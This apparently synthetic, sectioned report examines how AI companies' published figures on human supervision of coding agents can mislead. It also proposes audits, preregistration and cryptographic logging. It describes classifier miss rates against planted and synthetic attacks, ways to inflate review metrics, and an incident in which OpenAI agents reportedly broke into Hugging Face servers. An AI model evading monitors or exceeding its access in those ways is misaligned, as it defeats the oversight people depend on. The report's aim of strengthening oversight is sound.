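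Freedom to choose weakens the evidence even when every figure is accurate. Suppose a measure of supervision looks reassuring 90 percent of the time when oversight is good and 20 percent of the time when it is poor. A reader who starts out undecided, and sees a reassuring result on a measure the company chose in advance, should be about 82 percent confident that oversight is good:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

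Suppose the company calculates five independent measures and publishes the best one. At least one will look reassuring 67 percent of the time if oversight is poor (1 − 0.8⁵), and almost always if oversight is good. The same published result should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 60 percent. Real measures overlap, so the result would lose less of its value as evidence, but readers rarely know how many measures a company tried.

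### Two conclusions that suited Anthropic

Anthropic concluded from the habits of experienced users that rules should not require approval of every action. A company that sells agents has an interest in that conclusion, because mandatory approvals would make its product slower and more tiresome to use.

The data only weakly support the conclusion because they show what experienced users prefer, not what is safe. If experienced drivers checked their mirrors less often than beginners, that would not mean mirrors are unnecessary.

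In Anthropic's favour, its recommendation is modest. The company thinks it is too early to mandate a particular form of supervision, and it warns that its reassuring averages can hide riskier deployments. Its later experiment with paid testers also supports the recommendation better than the original data did.

The study's other convenient conclusion is that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the argument is that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these numbers are not directly comparable, because METR measured how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. A 50 percent success rate is also weak justification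 for leaving an agent unsupervised on important tasks.

The commercial interest was more direct in August, when Anthropic published its safety data in the same post that announced auto mode as the new default. In that post, Anthropic also credits auto mode with higher output, reporting that users among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). These customers chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. If the gain is real, it also makes more work for reviewers. With 25 percent more pull requests and the same hours, they have 20 percent less time for each.

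The choice of comparison also helped Anthropic. It tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is sensible for a company choosing between two defaults, but Anthropic's own data show that the average user is a low standard. A safety case needs evidence of how many dangerous actions get through, and of whether another arrangement, such as the classifier plus human approval of irreversible actions, would stop more of them.

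The August post also discloses weaknesses in auto mode. The classifier missed 11 percent of the planted commands. Willison emphasised this figure, though he accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo withheld some of its attacks so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them.

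Other unflattering figures in the post, such as the 97 percent approval rate, are less damaging to Anthropic. They discredit manual approval, which the company was replacing, and so strengthen the case for the new default. They would have been much more awkward for a company whose safety case relied on manual approval.

Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing enough detail for others to criticise. OpenAI has released no override rate for Codex, so critics have no such figure to check for favourable framing.

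### Industry funding in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether a company's interest changes its results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies funded in other ways. The results are risk ratios, which divide the rate among sponsored studies by the rate among the others.

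| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies had favourable results on effectiveness, about 64 percent of sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to show a difference in either direction. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

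Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the usual checks of method. They did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), and the review found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard assessments cannot explain. Some of the gap could have an innocent cause, for instance if companies mostly pay to test products that already look promising. But a sponsor can also get a more favorable result by asking an easier question, such as whether its drug beats a weak alternative, and a checklist of methods may not catch that.

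Nobody has made a similar comparison for studies of AI usage, so the 1.27 can't be used to correct Anthropic's figures. The bias could be larger, since a usage study often has no control group and no published plan. The last row of the table shows that sponsored studies had conclusions that were less likely to match their results, so anyone writing a safety case should rely on a company's measurements but draw their own conclusions from them.

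### Meta's 2020 election studies

Giving outsiders control over the research is one way to limit a company's influence. Meta, then called Facebook, tried this with a set of studies on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would record their plans and hypotheses in advance and publish their findings in open-access journals. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the writing. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

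The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours watching the teams at work. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, after the first four papers appeared. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

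Wagner's reasons concern access to data and control of the research agenda more than the results. The academics could not work with the raw data on individual users, and Meta refused to let them design new features that might reduce polarisation. Meta also refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

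Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show small effects, and the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. As Wagner told Hendrix, experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, so the order isn't proof of manipulation. He was more critical of a statement by the Meta executive Nick Clegg, whose claims went beyond the papers. Meta wanted to release the statement before the papers and held it back only after the academics objected.

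Advance plans did not solve every problem, because the product changed during the research. In one experiment, some users got a chronological news feed while the rest kept Facebook's algorithmic feed, which had a 40.9 percent lower share of untrustworthy content. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed around the election, partly to reduce misinformation. In separate data, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

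If the emergency changes caused that whole drop, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been about 22 percent instead of 41. This estimate is rough because the two analyses define untrustworthy content differently and cover different dates. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to influence the results, since platforms do not have to register such changes. They do not show that Meta did this. A provider of coding agents could similarly alter its prompts or its classifier during a study of supervision, so it should publish a dated list of product changes alongside the results.

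### Facebook's missing users

Companies also make mistakes that do not serve their interests. Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how people interacted with links. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that it included only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity on political pages made their leanings clear. Researchers had used the data for two years before Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error, according to Feinberg in *The Independent*. He compared the dataset with figures that Facebook released publicly.

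In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that the omission made the company look worse, although it would have been natural to suspect the opposite. Fake news accounted for 10 percent of clicks in December 2018 in the flawed data, compared with 7 percent after the correction.

Even 7 percent was nearly three times the 2.5 percent in a representative sample. The dataset left out every link with fewer than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they see. A minimum cluster size could distort supervision figures in the same way. Giglietto found the missing users only because Facebook had published two sets of figures that should have matched, which is a good reason for AI companies to publish overlapping figures too.

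### Pressure on researchers inside AI companies

Employees may also hold back findings that their employer would dislike. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports, based on *WIRED*'s sources, that he told colleagues the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes the same *WIRED* story, in which four sources claimed that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope.

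A second dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated policies on sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each had violated the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside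 evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company had not disclosed the specific violations.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive email, which she reported within minutes. They believe the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. In an internal memo shared with NPR, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agrees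 with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right, and none of it shows that OpenAI altered a research result. METR had already published its report on the incident in August. But the dismissals could discourage researchers even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because employees who don't know what the violation was can't tell which conversations are safe to have. A researcher who finds that users catch few dangerous actions might then never propose publishing the figure.

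Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

### When a figure becomes a target

If regulators or customers start to treat a supervision figure as evidence of safety, a company has a reason to raise that figure. It can do this by changing the product's design, without improving oversight.

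Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are irreversible. People approve or reject 500 of the actions, including ten of the irreversible ones, so the review rate is 50 percent. The company then adds prompts for 300 harmless file reads. The review rate rises to 80 percent, but people still review only ten of the 20 irreversible actions.

The company could raise other figures just as easily. With a "Start this task?" button, every session would count as involving a person. If an agent combines ten commands into one script, a single click to approve it can count as ten reviewed actions.

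None of this requires bad intent. A product team that tests 20 designs and keeps the one with the most interruptions may have chosen the design that irritates users most.

A catch rate from planted commands is harder to manipulate, but a company could still raise it by choosing obviously destructive commands or by planting every command early in a session, when Anthropic's testers did much better. To prevent this, someone outside the product team should choose the commands and their timing, and keep them secret, as Apollo did with some of its attacks. The company should also publish how often users reject harmless commands.

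### Commitments before the data exist

The company can reduce many of these problems by committing to an analysis plan before it knows the results. In a preregistered analysis, researchers deposit a dated plan with an outside body before they examine the data. For a coding agent, a plan filed in December might commit the company to reporting the share of irreversible commands that people reviewed between January and March, separately for each permission mode. The plan would define "irreversible" and specify the exact question for the classifier and the minimum group size. It would also name a result, such as a share below 60 percent, that the company would accept as evidence against its oversight claim.

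A provider sees its usage data continuously, so it could look at the figures first and then register a plan to fit them. The plan should therefore cover a period that has not yet begun. Researchers can still explore the data for unexpected patterns if they label those findings as exploratory. Preregistration doesn't make a poor question informative, since a company could register a plan to count approval clicks, follow it perfectly and learn almost nothing about effective oversight.

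Publishing on a schedule prevents a company from choosing a flattering time window. If Anthropic published turn lengths every quarter, a rise up to January and a decline afterwards would both appear. A missing quarter would also be obvious. When a definition has to change, the company can report results under both the old and new definitions for one period, as it would with a new classifier.

A public list of planned analyses would make unfavourable figures harder to hide, because readers could see which results were never published. If the company has a legitimate reason to keep a result secret, for example because it reveals ways around safeguards, it can say that it has withheld the result and explain why. Competition is harder to address. A company that publishes a catch rate of 14 percent may lose customers to a rival that has never measured its own, so voluntary disclosure puts the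 more honest company at a disadvantage. A legal duty on all large providers to publish the same few figures would remove that disadvantage. The monitoring duties in the EU AI Act do not require such publication for most coding agents.

Legal liability gives companies a reason not to publish misleading figures. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it opened inquiries into AI companies, though an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. Liability works best against plain falsehoods, such as an invented approval rate. It is much weaker against an accurate figure that a company chose because it is flattering, especially if a footnote contains the necessary caveats. While publication is voluntary, the risk of liability may also lead a company's lawyers to advise against releasing a figure at all. Liability for misleading statements would therefore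 be more useful combined with a duty to publish.

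## Studies and audits by outsiders

A company that commits to an analysis plan in advance still chooses the question and does the analysis. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups investigate their own questions using its usage data: METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic believes they were the first outsiders to run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

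### How the pilot worked

Anthropic chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a first attempt. That is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't show how the company would treat researchers it didn't know.

Each group wrote its own questions, with technical advice from Anthropic, and tested them on the public WildChat conversations. After the groups had a last chance to revise their questions, and after a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per group. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the totals and share a first write-up. Anthropic paid for all the runs on Claude data and, where necessary, for the groups' tests on WildChat.

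The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Accuracy leaves the most room for discretion, because a company could call almost any unwelcome interpretation inaccurate. Anthropic reports that in this pilot it asked for some corrections to how the write-ups described its tool.

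Anthropic also altered or removed a few of the open-ended clusters before handing over the results.

| Group | Conversations from | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT Lab | Claude.ai | 1.9 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.3 percent | 3.9 percent |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8 percent | 3.0 percent |

Oxford's figures leave out the badly worded question that Anthropic dropped. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, by the SALT researchers Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5 percent of conversations for breaking its usage policies. This is probably the 4.3 percent in the table, but outsiders can't confirm that without seeing the missing clusters.

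The company published the exact outputs that the groups received. They contain only 2,077 rows, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anyone can use them to recalculate a percentage, but not to check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

### Who leads in a conversation with Claude

The SALT study is the most directly relevant to supervision. Claude labelled 72 percent of the conversations it could classify as "human leads, AI assists". In another 18 percent, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. Anthropic summarised this as people usually directing and overseeing the work.

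That summary goes further than the question Claude answered. The category's definition was "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task", which describes what the AI needs, not what the person does. Suppose someone asks Claude about a rash, answers two questions about symptoms and follows the advice without checking it. The conversation fits the definition because Claude needed the answers, even though the person didn't oversee Claude's work.

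How much people direct the AI appears to depend on the task. In conversations about personal medical guidance, the AI worked alone or with minimal input only 5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when people wanted a presentation. Medical guidance depends on what the person tells the AI, whereas a request for slides can be complete in one message. Agents mostly do work that is more like making slides, producing or changing something, so a similar study of agents could well find a much lower share of human-led sessions. The SALT data came only from chats on Claude.ai and excluded Claude Code and Cowork, and Shao and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to agents.

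They also had little opportunity to test Claude's labels. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with Claude's. Accuracy was 56 percent at first, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100 percent on the same conversations. Because they fitted the wording to those ten, the final score is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations. Even ten correct answers on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of 74 percent.

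A second test measured how evenly Claude spread its answers across the categories, using normalised entropy:

H_norm = H / log K

Here K is the number of categories and H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero if every conversation gets the same label and reaches its maximum, log K, if all labels are equally common. The question about how users engaged with Claude's output scored 0.80, which shows that it separated conversations into groups, but labels assigned at random would score 1. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate any labels on the Claude conversations themselves.

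### What people do when the stakes are high

Shao and colleagues also had Claude classify what users did with its output, which is more relevant to oversight than who leads. People used the output unchanged in 21 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13 percent of the highest-stakes ones. They substantially reworked it in 46 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 60 percent of those with consequential tasks, such as tasks that affect outsiders or are hard to undo.

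At the highest level, which covers irreversible tasks and those with major legal, financial or public consequences, reworking fell back to 52 percent. The share of conversations in which users mainly asked for explanations almost doubled, from 11 to 21 percent. Shao and colleagues interpret this in their results as people scrutinising output most closely before relying on it, but warn in their conclusion that the same shift might weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most".

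Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may be looking for mistakes or may have given up judging the clause. Claude assigned each conversation only one main form of engagement, so the totals can't distinguish the two. A study of agents would have the same difficulty with users who ask an agent to explain a command before they approve it.

About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79 percent of those the user took active steps to resolve it. The 79 percent can't be used as the rate at which users catch mistakes, because Claude recognises friction from the conversation, and a mistake that the user doesn't notice may leave no sign of friction there.

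One of Anthropic's headline statements, that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, also needs correcting. Shao and colleagues found this in 56 percent of the conversations that had an actionable task, but 34 percent of all conversations had none, so the share of all conversations is about 37 percent. Outsiders can make this correction because Shao and colleagues published their own account with the denominators.

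### The unfinished studies

In early December 2026, Anthropic's page on the pilot still listed the write-ups from Oxford and METR as unfinished. Oxford is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Its early results link pushback from users to refusals and disagreement from Claude, which suggests that users also object when a model is being careful.

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, and its early results suggest that newer models save more. These results depend on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken a person without AI. METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

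The only group with data on agents studied productivity, so the group that studied human control had data only on chats. A second round could study human control of agents, for instance by measuring the share of Claude Code sessions in which a person approved an irreversible command. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest, but it found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it.

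### What remained under Anthropic's control

The pilot gave outsiders control over the questions and the conclusions, but Anthropic controlled most of the steps in between.

| Part of the study | Who controlled it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The researchers, with technical advice | The wording, where the researchers publish it |
| Sample | Anthropic | The stated dates, products and plans |
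| Classification | Anthropic, using Claude | Performance on public conversations |
| Transcripts | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Removal of clusters | Anthropic | How many, and the reasons given |
| Analysis and conclusions | The researchers | The calculations, from the published totals |

This arrangement protects against a company avoiding awkward questions or presenting the answers too favourably, but much less against faulty data. If a software error had dropped every session longer than an hour, all three groups would have unknowingly analysed incomplete data, as academics did with Facebook's. Imperial College London's outside audit of the pilot would not have found the error either, because it tested whether the clusters exposed users, not whether the counts were right.

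### Evaluators with access to confidential evidence

METR had much deeper access in a separate project on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The project shows what an evaluator can learn from a company's private figures, although its subject was not supervision.

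Anthropic told the public in August that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but more reassuring than the private text. Similarly, a company could truthfully announce that users review "most" irreversible commands when the figure is 51 percent, and an evaluator who sees both the announcement and the figure can point this out.

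In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. That reason would be hard to apply to a supervision rate, since knowing how often users reject commands does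 little to help a rival train a better model. An agreement to audit oversight could therefore allow far fewer redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR goes further and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies supply access and tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Anthropic can presumably still end the access, so an evaluator that wants to keep it has some reason to avoid conflict.

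More access won't help auditors if the company's claim is too vague to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This objection is strong against audits of whether a model might seize control, because there are no settled ways to measure that. It is weaker against audits of figures on human supervision, because a company can precisely define what counts as an approval or an irreversible command.

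### Other routes to the evidence

Researchers don't always have to ask the provider to cooperate. The table compares six alternatives, some of which still depend on the provider.

| Route | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access under EU law | A large platform's records, on the researchers' own questions | Services the law does not cover |
| Secure data room | Links between usage and other records, such as occupation | Labelling errors, if nobody may read the transcripts |
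| Donated transcripts | Whether labels match what happened | People who don't donate |
| Public code repositories | Whether anyone discussed, changed or reversed an agent's code | Private projects, and commands that leave no trace in the code |
| Logs at the company using the agent | Later reviews, repairs and incidents | Other companies |
| Surveys | Habits and intentions that no software records | Lapses that people don't notice or admit |

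Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of these routes that gives researchers a legal claim to a company's data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and studying systemic risks. The platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A coding agent is not obviously a platform or a search engine, so the article probably doesn't cover most of the records that matter for oversight. It is still a useful model because researchers who rely on it don't need the company's goodwill.

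A secure data room lets researchers combine sensitive datasets but take out only aggregate results. OpenAI used one in its 2025 study of ChatGPT use to compare how people in different occupations used the product. Researchers studying agents could use a data room to link permission settings to a customer's incident reports and see whether teams that approve more actions by hand have fewer accidents. The result would depend on the accuracy of the labels, which the OpenAI study generated with automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read users' messages.

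Researchers can check the labels directly when they have donated transcripts. METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff to estimate how much time the agent saved. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by people. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the people's, and most were higher. Staff also estimated their own time savings on some days, and all of these estimates were lower than those calculated from the transcripts.

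Two problems that METR encountered would also affect a study of supervision. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and a classifier could just as easily count silence as approval. In advanced workflows, one agent can start sessions for another, so a message that appears to come from a person may come from a model. METR checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. That would put the error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for that user. A provider's staff normally can't make even this simple check.

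The company that uses an agent can see what happens after the session. In the example of the payment test, the developer's employer has the agent's exported log and the history of its code. It could match the session to the repair she made that afternoon, which Anthropic's records omit, and count how many faulty changes reached customers. An outside researcher who collected such records from 50 employers could study how people review an agent's work after a session much better than the provider can, although employers with poor records or embarrassing incidents would be the least likely to take part.

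Surveys are weak evidence of how often people supervise but can show why supervision is changing. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, some of the company's engineers worry that they are becoming less able to supervise Claude's work effectively, a concern that an interruption rate would not show.

### How to audit an oversight figure

None of these routes tests whether a provider's published figure is correct. That requires an accuracy audit, which would start from one precisely defined number. For example, a company might report that between January and March, a person approved or rejected the irreversible commands in 75 percent of the sessions that contained any.

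The auditor first needs to know that the records are complete. The company would freeze a list of every session in the period, identified only by number, and the auditor would compare it with billing records. Each request to a model uses tokens, and a company has good reason to count them correctly when customers pay for them. If the listed sessions account for only 92 percent of the tokens billed for the agent, the records are incomplete. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so for them the auditor would use the meter that enforces their usage limits. For customers who reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the auditor would need those companies' totals.

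Next, the auditor would draw a random sample from the frozen list, so that the company could not choose which sessions to show. It would ask the users, and their employers where necessary, for permission to read the transcripts. Two readers would label each session without seeing the classifier's answer. The auditor should also compare the classifier's answers for users who consented with its answers for everyone invited. A large difference would suggest that the consenting users are unusual.

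Transcripts can't show sessions that the company never recorded, or what a person was doing at the keyboard. To fill these gaps, the auditor would run its own sessions through ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise, on several plans and in every permission mode. Its testers would follow scripts and keep their own record of what they did. In one session, a tester would read every command, and in another, the tester would turn on auto-approve and leave the room. In a third, an agent would process emails written by people who don't know it exists, which a classifier might wrongly count as human involvement. In a fourth, one agent would write messages to another.

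The auditor would reveal its accounts only after the company had frozen the list and the version of its classifier. If all 300 test sessions appear on the list, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the company loses fewer than 1 percent of sessions like them. The company would then run the classifier on the test sessions and give the auditor the label for each one, which raises no privacy problem because the auditor owns the accounts.

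In one test script, the tester should approve every command without reading it. The log will probably look the same as a careful reviewer's, and better software cannot entirely fix that. The auditor should therefore let the company write that people "approved or rejected" the commands, but not that they "reviewed" them.

Suppose the readers label 1,000 sessions that contain irreversible commands. They find that a person decided on the commands in 600, and the classifier agrees on 588 of those. It also reports a human decision in 100 of the other 400. Its true-positive rate is then 98 percent and its false-positive rate 25 percent, and correcting the published figure gives:

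(0.75 − 0.25) / (0.98 − 0.25) ≈ 0.68

The margin of error on this corrected rate is about 2 percentage points if the sessions the auditor read are typical. The auditor must also allow for the missing records. If the missing 8 percent of tokens correspond to 8 percent of the relevant sessions, the true rate lies between 63 percent (if nobody decided on the commands in the missing sessions) and 71 percent (if somebody always did). The company's figure of 75 percent would have been enough for a safety case that needs 70 percent, but the audited range is not.

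## Cryptographic and hardware checks on reported figures

An auditor who compares a company's session list with its billing records must still trust the company on some points, such as whether it ran the agreed classifier on every session. Cryptography and special hardware can replace part of this trust with checks that anyone can repeat.

Suppose the developer with the failing payment test approves the install command, and her software signs the approval. The provider adds it to a log that it can extend but not secretly rewrite. An agreed program then calculates how often people approved or rejected commands, and the provider publishes the rate with a proof. Tools exist for each step, but most systems that use them were not built to measure human supervision.

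### Signing and logging one approval

When the developer clicks "Yes", her software creates a record of the command, her answer and the time. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that stays on her machine. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the record since.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a log for agents in which each event has a field for human approval. The field records the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time. The authors recommend a signature that ties the approver to that specific action.

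Even so, a signature shows which key was used but not who used it. The provider usually writes the software that holds the key, and a coding agent that can run commands on the developer's machine might be able to use the key itself. A hardware key that signs only when someone touches it would prevent this, but a person can touch it without reading the command.

The provider next computes a hash of the record, a fingerprint that is always 32 bytes long under the common SHA-256 method. Changing one character of the record produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. By publishing the hash, the provider commits to the record without publishing the record itself. Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashes do not hide values that are easy to guess. If a record contained only "approved" or "rejected", anyone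 could hash both words to see which matched, so each record should also include a long random number.

A Merkle tree lets the provider commit to a million records with a single hash. The provider hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that the developer's approval is in the tree, the provider sends her the neighbouring hash at each level. She combines these with her own hash, level by level, and checks that the result matches the published root. Each level halves the number of hashes, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses this method for billions of certificates.

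The provider also has to publish the root somewhere it cannot alter. Otherwise it could keep two versions of the log, showing one to the auditor and the other to customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 events. Including the previous record's hash in each new record exposed reordering, and exposed edits and deletions anywhere but the very end of the log. Merkle trees exposed those at the end too, but only publishing the roots on a public blockchain exposed a second version of the log.

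Recording an event took only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Publishing a root for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A provider and an auditor who agree in advance on a neutral timestamping service don't need a blockchain.

### Proving which program calculated the rate

The published root fixes the data, but the provider could still calculate the rate incorrectly. One safeguard is trusted hardware, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software it loads at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can compare the measurement in this signed statement, called an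 attestation, with that of the published source code to confirm which program ran. Recent Nvidia chips extend the protection to the GPU, where large language models run.

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job mathematically, showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the prover writes the calculation as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime, then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. For the approval rate, the equations would require that every record under the published root is counted exactly once and that the number of human decisions divided by the number of commands equals the published rate.

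Much of such a proof consists of checking sums. A technique called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a million records need about 20. The prover must answer a random challenge in each round, and a prover with a false total will almost certainly fail. Checking a finished proof takes milliseconds to seconds and requires no trust in a chip maker. But the provider needs the records to build the proof, so the method hides them only from outsiders. Trusted hardware can hide them from the provider too.

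### Google's system for private insights

Google's private counts of Recorder topics rely on several of these tools. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the process:

1. The phone of a user who has opted in encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it.
2. A key service inside trusted hardware gives the decryption key only to programs on that list.
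3. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that also runs inside trusted hardware, assigns the transcript to a topic.
4. Another program adds up the topics, adds the noise that differential privacy requires, and releases only the noisy totals.

Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. Anyone can rebuild the programs from their source code and compare the results with the log.

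Cheu and colleagues designed the system for billions of uploads a day, but its language model limits what it can do. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon (2026) reports that Google's production workloads still ran only on ordinary processors, with up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, and that models with more than 20 billion parameters remained a challenge. Google wants to move the work to faster chips, which would also let it run private clustering inside trusted hardware. Its existing Private AI Compute service could help. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the service runs Google's frontier models on the company's own AI chips in a protected environment, though it answers users' requests and does not produce statistics.

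As in Urania, the privacy guarantee that Cheu and colleagues describe applies to each upload separately, although Google Research calls it user-level.

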